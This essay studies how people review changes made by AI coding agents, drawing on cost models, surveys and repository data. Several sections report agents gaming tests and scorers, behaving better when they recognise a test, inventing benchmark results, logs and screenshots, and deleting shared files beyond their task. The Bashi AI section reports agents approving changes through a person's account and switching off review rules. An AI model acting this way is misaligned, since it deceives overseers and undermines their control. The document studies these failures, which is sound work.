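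An operator who forwards work unread is therefore not necessarily lazy, and on these figures does little harm. The residual risk is 0.9%, the same as when a human author tests a change and an approver reads it. If the operator read the work, the risk would fall to 0.27%.

But these figures hold only if the agent's tests are good and the approver keeps reviewing carefully. Suppose the tests miss 80% of defects because the agent wrote them from the same misunderstanding as the code, and the approver misses half because they assumed the operator had read the change. The residual risk is then 4%, and the operator's reading would keep 2.8 defects out of production instead of 0.63. The operator can't easily tell which case applies, because the tests pass in both.

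### How careless agents are

Whether a team is right to presume its agents are careless depends on the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also reports the tracker's figures for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (both 4.1%), Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%).

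*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. One agent, told to free up space in a shared store of build files, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Gray Swan ran each variant only five times, so the small differences among the best models may not mean much, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance.

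A low cheating rate doesn't make an agent a careful author, because the rate doesn't count honest mistakes, such as wrongly believing that the bank discards duplicate requests. The rate also depends heavily on the test. Gray Swan's tracker gives Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 the same rate, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that on a different set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%.

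In one of these tasks, peralice added a line to the instructions saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, newer models may cheat less when they recognise a test than they do in everyday work, which would make low cheating rates in tests less reassuring.

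Agents also misreport what they have done. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, gives cheating rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. According to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked. AISI doesn't assume the models intended to deceive, but warns that cheating could mislead users when success is hard to verify. The same risk applies to an operator who doesn't try to verify it.

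The false reports can be specific. For *Why do models task game*, researchers reran the end of a session in which DeepSeek v4 Pro could not get reliable timings for its work. In 38 of 100 reruns, the model put invented benchmark results in the description of the change. When an automated reviewer asked whether the code met the speed requirement, the model invented results in 109 of 691 replies. In another task, the user wanted to review a screenshot that the agent had no way to take. In 22 of 175 runs, the agent supplied a mock-up without saying that it was one. The researchers had picked a session that went wrong and a task that the agent could not complete, so the rates are probably lower in ordinary work.

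In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the evaluation group METR also lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and used some deception. The list can't be used to estimate how common such cases are, because nobody counted the sessions that went well.

### Whether agents take more care when told of a review

*Why do models task game* also tested whether DeepSeek v4 Pro took more care when its instructions mentioned a reviewer. The agent had to add an automatic check to a library and make sure its own work passed, which meant fixing many existing errors. In 69 of 100 runs, it didn't fix them. It took fewer shortcuts when told a grader would inspect the check and undo unsatisfactory work. The improvement was smaller when the grader was a simple pattern-matching script than when it was a senior engineer who maintained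 the code.

This resembles the accountability effect in people. However, the agent's instructions also included a warning that it would have to start from scratch if the grader was dissatisfied, and that warning may have mattered more than who was looking.

At other times, the same model relied on the check. In a session with unreliable timings, it declared its change ready in 73 of 96 reruns. When a message announced that an automated speed test would now run on the change, it declared the change ready in 55 of 57. In one run it reasoned, "Let CI validate; if it fails, we iterate" (CI means the automated tests). This is much like a human author leaving the tests unfinished to see whether the reviewer objects.

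A check may also affect only what the checker will see. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B cheated at a guessing puzzle in 41 of 98 runs. When told that a grader would read its log of guesses, it cheated in 45 of 94 runs, and in 26 of those it made up log entries. It cheated much less when told that the grader would read all its commands. The loan officers in Brown and colleagues' study adapted to their checkers in much the same way.

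An operator who is available to answer questions may help more than a warning about a grader. In a task with a faulty test that no honest solution could pass, letting the agent ask the user a question cut cheating from 12.2% of runs to 0.4%.

These experiments counted shortcuts and false reports but not honest mistakes, so they don't show whether an agent tests a change more thoroughly when a person will approve it.

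### How one accepted shortcut leads to others

An approver who lets a shortcut through may make later agents less careful too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong and rejected correct code. They could pass only by writing code to game that test, which their instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test.

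When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record showing their teammates' code and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The wording of the approval rule also affected how often agents cheated. When Vaid told agents in the instructions that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, with no teammate's example to follow. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated. An organisation that tells its agents a change can go live once the tests pass may be encouraging them to satisfy only the tests.

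Seeing a cheat could still lead agents to cheat after a reviewer had rejected it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record also cheated, perhaps because the rejected code still showed them how. Warnings from an honest teammate worked well only when the record didn't show that the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% cheated when it showed that the system had.

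Models differed here too. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The gap narrowed to 39% versus 32% when a new agent continued from the first one's written notes.

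Few real projects contain a test that correct code can't pass, so cheating should be rarer in ordinary work than in Vaid's experiments. But agents read the code that others have merged, so a shortcut that gets past an approver can serve as an accepted example until somebody removes it.

### What reviewers have noticed

The best evidence on whether operators do their part comes from the people who review their changes. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads. They then surveyed 2,590 others, sampled at random from people who had recently commented on code there.

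One interviewee described authors who send out whatever the agent produced and expect other people to be "the checks and balances". Another said that when authors are asked about a choice in their code, they reply that the AI did it and they left it like that. A third had tried to coach an agent through the person operating it, and complained of "zero responsibility on the authors". An author's record had also become a less reliable guide to how closely reviewers should read a change, and one interviewee now felt obliged to read every change as if an intern had written it.

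Survey respondents reported how often they encountered various problems, and whether this was more or less often than before colleagues began writing code with AI. Between 242 and 317 people answered each comparison question.

| Problem | Met at least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% | More often |
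| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% | More often |
| The reviewer was less thorough than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% | More often |
| A poorly explained change took extra time to understand | 34% | 42% | 25% | More often |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% | More often |
| The author should have caught the problems | 31% | 35% | 28% | None |
| Evidence of adequate testing was missing | 40% | 34% | 34% | None |
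| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% | Less often |
| The same kinds of mistakes kept appearing | 23% | 24% | 32% | Less often |
| The author's revisions did not address comments | 14% | 24% | 31% | Less often |

These answers fit the division of duties better than they fit a general decline in care. Agents readily write tests and descriptions, and reviewers did not complain more often about either. Authors' ability to explain a change, which depends more on the operator, got worse. The fit isn't perfect, though, because about as many respondents said they now lacked the author's reasoning more often (31%) as said they lacked it less often (33%).

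Interviewees gave a bleaker account than survey respondents. Newman and colleagues suggest that this is partly because interviewees were senior developers with heavy review loads, some of whom worked on old code that AI handles badly. The amount of reviewing alone could make a difference. If 30% of changes contain avoidable mistakes, a reviewer who goes from reading 20 changes a week to 40 will see 12 with such mistakes instead of six, and the mistakes will cause twice as much work.

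The two groups may also have had different problems in mind. Interviewees complained that the tests agents write can be empty or fit the code too closely, while the survey question was about missing evidence of testing. One interviewee suggested that AI had increased the number of changes that come with tests. A reviewer who sees passing tests may no longer report missing evidence, even if the tests prove very little.

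The figure for problems that authors should have caught could also have stayed flat because avoidable mistakes became more common while reviewers found a smaller share of them. Reviewers can report only the problems they find, and many said they were reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted. Suppose avoidable mistakes rose from 30 to 45 per hundred changes while the share that reviewers found fell from 60% to 40%. Reviewers would find 18 mistakes in both cases, but the number they missed would rise from 12 to 27.

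The survey is still better evidence of how common these problems are, because the interviewees were not typical. But only 9% of the people invited responded, and with about 300 answers per comparison, the survey could easily have missed a modest rise in carelessness.

Of the respondents, 31% agreed that authors now take comments on their code less personally, while 12% disagreed. Operators may therefore have less to lose from a critical comment. In the earlier example, the author lost only 10 from a failure but 20 from a critical comment, so a reviewer gave the author more reason to take care. If an operator loses only 5 from the comment, because it seems to be about the agent's code, the same reviewer lowers the expected loss from each defect from 10 to 6.5 and gives the operator less reason to take care.

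Reviewers' work has changed too. Among respondents, 71% said that reviewers' attention has shifted towards design and purpose, while 14% disagreed. Reviewers also spend more effort checking that a change solves the right problem (56% agreed, 15% disagreed), though an operator could often settle that before submitting the change. Authors discuss designs with reviewers less in advance (44% agreed, 20% disagreed). More than half of respondents found reviewing more draining than before and had less patience for it, and 62% said that it felt less like mentoring.

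Keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder for 56% of respondents and easier for 22%. Most had used AI to help them review, and most thought it improved the speed and quality of their reviews, but those who used it did not find it easier to keep up. After relying on AI, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient.

Respondents chose the two most helpful remedies they had seen, and the most popular returned work to the operator. Of those who answered, 27% chose an expectation that authors review their own changes before submitting them, and 26% chose giving reviewers more context about the author's intent. Newman and colleagues did not measure whether either remedy reduces defects.

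### When an agent also submits the approval

Approvers can also delegate their work to agents, and a change may then go live without anyone having read it. From 3 October 2026, Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software, consistently enforced a rule that every change to its main codebase needed a passing test run and an approval from an account other than the author's. Manji (2026), the company's technical lead, examined the records in *Who Approved This?*. All 263 changes merged over the next two weeks, excluding routine updates by a bot, met the rule. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. At least 57 of those 71 also contained work by agents. GitHub, which hosted the code, recorded each of these approvals as Manji's.

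Manji had made some of these decisions and had an agent pass them on, had left others to agents, and had kept no record of which were which. A person may therefore have read some of the 71 changes before they were approved. Where nobody read the change, the second check was probably much weaker than it looked, because all the company's agents ran on the same product, Anthropic's Claude Code. In the earlier example, Swain and Guttmann's "high dependence" roughly doubled the number of defects that passed both checks.

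An engineer approved the other 192 changes, but agents helped review some of them. One of the company's two engineers told Manji that agents read the code line by line, ran the tests and drafted the review, and that the engineer then checked their findings and made the decision. Manji points out that an engineer who works this way may miss the same problems as the agents, because the engineer checks only what the agents found. Both engineers said their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the edit. In one case, the automated tests had passed, but when the engineer ran a test five times, it failed three times.

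Written instructions did not reliably restrain the agents. In August, an agent merged two changes when it was supposed only to do research and report its findings. Before October, agents repeatedly switched off enforcement of the approval rule to merge particular changes, mostly under an emergency exception. Even a rule barring operators from approving their own agents' changes would not have guaranteed that a second person looked at them, because agents could act through a colleague's account.

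This was one company with three engineers, and Manji manages the two who answered the questions. But the same gap can occur wherever agents use people's accounts, because the account name no longer shows whether a person made the decision.

Even when a person made the decision, the author's work could remain unfinished. One engineer approved two agent-built changes on condition that somebody first fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged through Manji's account without the fix. The engineer later submitted the fix for one of them as a separate change.

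## Whether people look harder or less hard at agents' changes

Reviewers say they trust agents' changes less than people's and want more evidence before approving them. Records from GitHub show little sign of this extra scrutiny. People write fewer review comments on agents' changes, projects merge them sooner, and reviewers who see many of them approve a growing share. But agents were improving over the same period, so the records can't show whether reviewers have relaxed too much.

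Approvers who think an agent is careless may check its changes more carefully, an effect called social compensation. Once the agent has usually been right, they may become complacent and check too little. The same approver could do both, starting out suspicious and relaxing after a few months of good changes.

### What happens to review when agents improve

The cost model from earlier shows how an approver should respond to a better agent. Take the approver with logarithmic costs who stops taking care once the residual risk is down to k/B, here 0.02. Treat the agent's care as fixed, and let d be the share of its changes that still contain a defect when they reach the approver. If the approver misses a share m of those defects, the residual risk is d × m. As long as d is above 0.02, the approver's best choice is the m that gives

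d × m = 0.02

If 20% of the agent's changes are defective, the approver reads carefully enough to miss only 10% of the defects, and the residual risk is 2%. If a new model then lowers the defect rate to 5%, the approver reads less carefully and misses 40% of the defects, so the residual risk is still 2%. The approver's effort falls from about 4.6 to 1.8 in the units used earlier, but users don't benefit. At a defect rate of 1%, the approver's best choice is to stop reading. The residual risk is then 1%, so users do benefit, but only because the agent's defect rate is now below the 2% risk the approver was already accepting.

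This result is unusually stark because the curve for review effort is logarithmic. With the steeper curve used earlier, cutting the agent's error rate from 20% to 5% lowers the residual risk from 4.5% to 2.2%. Users then get some of the benefit, but their risk only halves when the agent's error rate falls by three quarters.

The analysis so far assumes that the approver knows the agent's true defect rate. In practice, the approver has to guess the rate and reads as carefully as that guess warrants. The table again uses logarithmic costs.

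| True defect rate | Rate the approver believes | Share of defects the approver misses | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| 1% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| 20% | 5% | 40% | 8% |
| 20% | 40% | 5% | 1% |

An approver who wrongly believes that the rate is 5% leaves four times the risk they intended, while one who wrongly believes it is 40% leaves half. In this model, social compensation and complacency are the same response to different beliefs, but too much trust is the worse error. An approver who is too suspicious puts in an extra 1.4 of effort and prevents an expected loss of 1. One who is too trusting saves 2.8 of effort but adds an expected loss of 6, not counting what users lose.

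Approvers can easily come to trust an agent too much, because they see only the defects they catch. Suppose an approver never hears about failures in production and estimates the agent's defect rate as the share of changes in which they have found a defect. If the true rate is 20%, this does little harm. The approver catches nine defects in ten at first, slightly underestimates the rate, and settles at a residual risk of about 2.3%.

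With a true rate of 5%, the same habit leads the approver to stop reading changes altogether. They begin by missing 40% of defects, so they find one in 3% of changes and conclude that the rate is 3%. They then read less carefully and find defects in only 1.7% of changes. That is below their threshold of 2%, so they stop reading, and the residual risk rises to 5%. Users end up with more than twice the risk they had with the worse agent. With these costs, this happens whenever the true rate is below 8%. News of production failures would interrupt the process if somebody traced each failure to the change that caused it.

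### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

Cymek and colleagues tested whether people look less carefully when a reliable machine has already checked the same thing. They asked 42 students to search 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The students viewed each image through a small window that they moved across it, as in Cymek's mammogram experiment.

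Some participants worked alone. The others checked boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected already. They had watched the arm move from board to board with a webcam in its gripper, and they could hear it working behind a partition. But the researchers had scripted the robot's marks. It marked all 72 defects in the first three quarters of the images, then missed five of the 24 in the last quarter.

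People who worked after the robot found 3.3 of those five defects on average and missed 34%, while people who worked alone found 4.2 and missed 15%. Yet the two groups seemed to work equally hard. Both uncovered about nine tenths of each image, sped up from about 19 seconds per image to about 11, and said they had put a lot of effort into the search and felt responsible for it.

Cymek and colleagues suggest that people who followed the robot kept moving the window but paid less attention to what it showed. Similarly, in studies of pilots, most looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but failed to notice that the mode was wrong for the situation. If approvers behave the same way, a software team can't tell from how long they spend on a change or which files they open whether they are still likely to notice a mistake.

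The evidence for this drop is thin because it comes from five defects and about 20 people in each group. The reported p value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. In an earlier experiment that Cymek and colleagues describe, people worked alone, with another person or with a robot to fill gift bags with cotton balls. Their output did not differ, but they tended to report the least effort with the robot.

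People may also have missed the defects because they were rare. People working alone had 24 defects to find in every 80 images, while people following the robot had no unmarked defects to find in the first 240 images and five in the last 80. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so those following the robot might have missed more even if they had tried just as hard. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving a group of people working alone equally few defects.

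Even so, the robot was worth having. In the last quarter, the robot and a person together found about 93% of the defects, while people working alone found about 80% over the whole experiment. The danger is assuming that the person still catches 85% of the defects the robot misses.

In Cymek's similar experiment with a supposed human partner, people who inspected second found about as many of the targets their partner had missed as people working alone did. This might mean people check less carefully after a machine than after a colleague, but the two tasks differed and both experiments were small.

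### Monitoring machines that are usually right

Researchers have studied complacency for much longer in people who supervise automated systems, such as pilots. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reviews this work. Both experts and novices are more likely to miss a failure when the system is highly reliable. In one experiment, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand. This weakens the case for relying on social compensation, because the extra vigilance did not fully offset the effect of using automation.

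Having other tasks seems to matter a great deal. In another experiment that Merritt and colleagues describe, the automation's reliability affected people's monitoring when they had several tasks to do, but not when monitoring was their only task. People apparently move their attention to the tasks that aren't automated. Putting the automated task in the middle of the screen did not prevent this. Approvers nearly always have changes of their own to write, so these results suggest they are more likely to become complacent than Cymek and colleagues' participants, who had nothing else to do.

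Paying less attention to a reliable machine can be sensible, which makes complacency difficult to measure. Some researchers count a person as complacent only if they miss a failure. Others object that this defines complacency by its consequences, and would instead compare how often the person checks with how often they ought to. The cost model gives a standard for how often they ought to check. By that standard, an approver who stops reading the changes of an agent with a 1% defect rate is not complacent, even if a defect eventually gets through, but one who treats an agent with a 20% defect rate as if the rate were 5% is complacent even in a month when no defects get through.

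Approvers can also miss a larger share of defects when defects are rarer, even if they try equally hard, and the model leaves this out. Suppose an approver misses 30% of defects when 20% of changes have one, but 50% when only 2% do. The share of changes with a missed defect falls from 6% to 1%, so when the agent produces a tenth as many defects, users still get a sixth as many. The approver saves no effort by missing more. Automated tests and AI reviewers have the same effect when they remove defects before a person reads the change, and the defects they leave are probably harder to spot as well.

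### What happens to agents' pull requests

GitHub's public records show what reviewers do only when it leaves a trace. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,616 pull requests by agents with 5,574 by people in the same projects, all of which had at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity.

| Measure | Agents' changes | People's changes |
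|---|---|---|
| Received a recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| Of those reviewed, by people only | 8% | 25% |
| Of those reviewed, by people and AI | 34% | 22% |
| Of those reviewed, by AI only | 58% | 53% |
| Any recorded human participation, out of all changes | 30% | 31% |

People took part about equally often whether an agent or a person had written the change, but 26% of their comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on people's changes. Once these instructions and messages to other automated tools are excluded, Duma and colleagues' counts work out at about 43 human comments per 100 changes by agents, compared with 74 per 100 changes by people.

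These figures don't prove that people looked less hard. An approval without comment counts as no review, even if the approver read every line, while "thanks" counts as a human review comment. Duma and colleagues also did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. The safest conclusion is that agents' changes did not attract the extra human comments we would expect from social compensation.

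Findings on how often people review agents' changes depend heavily on when the data was collected. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2.5 million pull requests from 2,860 public projects, up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' changes that projects merged had no human review. By February 2026 this had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the figure of about 14% for people's changes.

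Agents' changes were still merged faster than people's. The median time to merge an agent's change rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to between two and three hours in early 2026, while the median for people's changes rose from about five hours to eight. Half of agents' changes received no review comments, compared with 38% of people's. Agents' changes also drew less discussion in proportion to their length, so size alone does not explain the difference.

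Whether these reviews count as a second check depends on whether the agent or its operator is considered the author. Averaged across projects, the operator was the only person to take part in 40% of agents' merged changes, and somebody else took part in another 25%. If the agent is the author, a second party looked at about 65% of its changes, compared with the 48% of people's changes that somebody other than the author discussed. The 65% falls to 25% if the operator is the author. The lower figure seems a better guide to how often a change gets a fresh reading, because an operator who has just explained the task to the agent is unlikely to question its purpose. Operators merging alone may also explain some of the speed, since they don't have to wait for anyone.

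### How there can be more rounds and less review

Another set of records seems to show people putting more work into reviewing AI-written code. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code.

People could still be reviewing agents' changes less overall, because the average number of rounds covers only the changes they discuss. Suppose people discuss 40 of every 100 changes by colleagues, for two rounds each, and 30 of every 100 changes by agents, for 2.24 rounds each. The conversations about agents' changes are 12% longer, but every 100 changes by agents get about 67 rounds in total, compared with 80 for colleagues' changes.

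More rounds of review don't necessarily mean more scrutiny either. A reviewer who has to repeat a request because the agent misinterpreted it adds a round without looking for anything new. Agents also revise their work within minutes, and asking them doesn't bother anyone, so a reviewer may request small edits that they wouldn't ask of a colleague. And if people leave the simple changes to AI reviewers, the changes they discuss themselves will be the difficult ones.

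AI reviewers may not make up for missing human ones. In Zhong and colleagues' data, developers adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions, a significantly lower share than they adopted from human reviewers. Developers may have ignored some correct suggestions, but a change that only an AI tool has commented on has probably not had a review equivalent to a person's.

### Whether the same reviewers relax over time

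Complacency is a change in one person's behaviour, so the best records for detecting it cover the same reviewers over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared each reviewer's earlier reviews with their later ones. Their data covered 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents.

These people approved 27.9% of the time in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. (Most of the other reviews contained comments but no verdict.) Requests for changes fell from 11.2% of reviews to 5.6%, and comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Between the first half of their reviews and the second, 52% of these people became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% stayed the same.

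Yu and colleagues argue that this looks more like habituation (responding less to something seen repeatedly) than a reasonable growth in trust. Their main evidence is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. They say reviewers who had merely learned to trust agents would approve more changes but inspect them just as closely.

That argument is weak for two reasons. In the cost model, a reviewer who correctly learns that an agent makes fewer mistakes should inspect its work less closely, so reduced effort doesn't distinguish reasonable trust from complacency. Comments also measure how many problems a reviewer raises, not how hard the reviewer looked. If the agents' code improved, a reviewer who kept reading every line would approve more of it and have fewer problems to point out. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality and acknowledge that this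 leaves both explanations open.

They do have better evidence that improvements in the agents don't explain the whole rise in approval. When they separated the effect of how many changes a person had reviewed from the effect of the date, approval rose with experience and hardly at all with the date. If better models were the cause, approval should have risen over time for newcomers and veterans alike. But each reviewer's experience grows as the months pass, so statistics can only partly separate the two. A reviewer's experience may also improve the code, since someone who has worked with an agent for months may have written better instructions for it.

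Approval of people's changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient towards everyone. People's changes had the higher approval rate in January, but by June agents' changes were about ten percentage points ahead. The changes had not become shorter. This suggests that reviewers' opinion of agents in particular had improved, whether or not the agents deserved it.

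The median delay before a review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but the length of the wait is weak evidence of how long reviewers spent reading the changes.

Agarwal and colleagues see their finding, that fewer agents' changes go unreviewed, as the opposite of Yu and colleagues', but both could be true. Agarwal and colleagues looked at whether anybody wrote a review, and Yu and colleagues looked at what happened in the reviews that were written. A project could start requiring a human review for every agent's change while its reviewers, who have more changes to read and increasingly believe they are fine, put less effort into each. Most of the decline in unreviewed changes also came after Yu and colleagues' data end.

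### What reviewers say they require

Developers say they are much more suspicious than these records suggest. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 developers from 31 countries matching questions about reviewing changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI. About half had reviewed more than 40 AI-written changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports more answers from what appears to be the same survey, including those in the last row of the table.

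| Answer | People's changes | AI-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 53% | 16% |
| What most often suffices for approval: tests that cover the risky behaviour | 41% | 24% |
| What most often suffices for approval: being able to reason through every critical case | 29% | 55% |
| Would block a change if part of it could not be verified in time | 19% | 44% |
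| Would stop reviewing if it was unclear who owned the change | 15% | 29% |
| Would probably accept a reorganisation of the code that should not change its behaviour, without further explanation, if the tests passed | 52% | 20% |

Overall, 61% said they require more evidence for AI-written changes, 28% about the same and 11% less. They said they rely less on the author's reasoning and more on tests, which 65% run or inspect for AI-written changes and 52% for people's. They also said they spend a larger share of their reviewing time running the code and a smaller share reading the description. They did not report making more kinds of check.

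Reviewers examine tests more but accept them less often as grounds for approval. This makes sense if an agent wrote the tests, because a reviewer can learn a lot by running such a test and still doubt that it covers the case that matters.

These answers support social compensation, but only as a description of what people think they do. The survey always asked about changes written by people first, on the same page as the question about AI, and told participants that it was comparing the two. This invites participants to report a difference, and few developers want to admit that they approve a machine's work with little scrutiny. But more than a third said they trusted AI-written changes at least as much as people's, so not all participants gave the cautious answer.

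One respondent used to glance over added tests but had "started reviewing them with maximum scrutiny". Only a fifth of Rahman and colleagues' respondents would probably accept an AI-written reorganisation of code without further explanation, even if it passed the tests. But in Agarwal and colleagues' data, projects that sometimes merged agents' changes without human review did so for 69% of changes to tests, 41% of changes that reorganised code and 25% of bug fixes. For people's changes, the rates were between 8% and 14% for every type of work.

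The comparison is rough, because the respondents didn't necessarily work on those projects, and the records include the months in 2025 when unreviewed merging was most common. Reviewers who answer surveys may also be more careful than most. But the gap is wide enough that a team can't rely on its approvers' stated standards as evidence of what they do.

People are more willing to admit that they fall short of their standards than that their standards are low. Many reviewers in Newman and colleagues' survey admitted they were less thorough than they wanted to be. An approver can sincerely require more evidence from an agent but lack the time or patience to examine it.

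Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3,100 articles and online discussions about code review and found accounts of both closer and less careful reading. One developer treats AI-written code like an overconfident junior's and reads "every line like it's a puzzle". Others report that senior engineers approve code because it looks professional. Neat formatting and conventional names used to suggest a careful author. An agent produces them whether or not the code is right, so a reviewer who judges by appearance will underestimate the defect rate and, as in the model, read too little.

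### When only the label changes

In ordinary work, an agent's change differs from a colleague's in many ways besides authorship. It may be longer or tidier, or come from an operator who can't explain it. Experimenters can remove these differences by showing everyone the same code and varying only what they say about its origin. Rahman and colleagues summarise three such experiments, whose results were mixed.

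Huang and colleagues (2020) showed 37 students pull requests attributed to a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted those attributed to a machine slightly less often. The supposed machine was an automatic repair tool of a kind that predates today's agents, so the result may not apply to agents. Tang and colleagues (2024) gave 28 students AI-written code to check and repair, and told only some of them where it came from. Those who were told did more of some kinds of checking and performed better. This is the clearest experimental support for the idea that people look harder at a machine's work, but the students were repairing code, not deciding whether to approve somebody else's change.

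The largest and most recent experiment found no such effect. Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 385 developers to accept or reject a proposed revision to some code, and varied whether the label named a human or an AI and how complex the code was. The label made no statistically supported difference to their decisions, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

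One possible reason is that developers in 2026 no longer expect an AI to write worse code than a stranger. In the cost model, a label changes how carefully the approver reads only if it changes the defect rate the approver expects. Rahman and colleagues' respondents reported lower trust, but they were thinking of everything that comes with an agent's change, including whether anyone understands it. An experiment that holds the code constant and gives no information about an operator removes most of those reasons for distrust.

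A few decisions in one sitting can't show complacency either, since participants have no run of good changes to get used to. Researchers would have to give developers a long series of labelled changes, put defects in some of the later ones, and compare how many defects they catch under each label. The robot experiment came closest, with 240 images before the first missed defect, but it compared people following the robot with people working alone. It also lasted about 90 minutes, while an approver may see the same agent's work every day for a year.

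## Whether one human approver can be the safeguard

One human approver can stop a plainly dangerous change, as long as nobody can carry it out without them. To catch subtler defects, the approver also needs time to read the change, enough understanding to judge it, the power to refuse it and a reason to use that power. Many people who approve agents' changes seem to be short of time or understanding. There seems to have been no approver in an outage at Amazon that involved a coding agent.

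### How many minutes each change gets

The work of reviewing changes can grow quickly, as it did at Meta. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the number of changes each developer submitted per month rose by 51% in a year, and they attribute more than 80% of that growth to agents. The changes that people merged also contained 106% more lines of code on average. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review. Meta now lets software approve some low-risk changes without a person.

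Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026), in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, surveyed 100 developers at five companies, who spent a median of about three hours a week on review, or 36 minutes a working day. An approver who used that time to read three changes of 50 lines each would have 12 minutes for each change. If every change needs one approver, the average developer has to approve as many changes as they submit, so the approver's load grows as fast as authors' output. If the time for review stays fixed, the approver then has less time for each change.

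| | Changes per day | Lines per change | Minutes per change | Seconds per line | Minutes a day needed to keep the original pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 3 | 50 | 12 | 14.4 | 36 |
| After a year of growth at Meta's rate | 4.5 | 103 | 7.9 | 4.6 | 112 |
| After a second year at the same rate | 6.8 | 212 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 348 |

In the first year, the time per change falls by a third, but the time per line falls by more than two thirds. Suppose the approver missed 30% of defects at the original pace and that, as with the logarithmic costs used earlier, each halving of the miss rate takes the same extra time per line. At the new pace, they would miss 68%. If 3% of changes reach them with a defect, the residual risk rises from 0.9% to 2.0%. There are also 50% more changes, so more than three times as many defects reach production.

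Lines are a crude measure of work, because an agent may add long but simple tests that an approver can read quickly. Approvers can also spend more time on review, and at many companies they do. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, estimate the effect of coding agents by comparing firms that adopted them at different times. The November version of their paper, as summarised by Woodruff (2026) in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. After a firm adopted agents, the number of changes rose by 36% and lines by 44%. Changes took 56% longer to get approval, and reviewers left 39% more comments on each.

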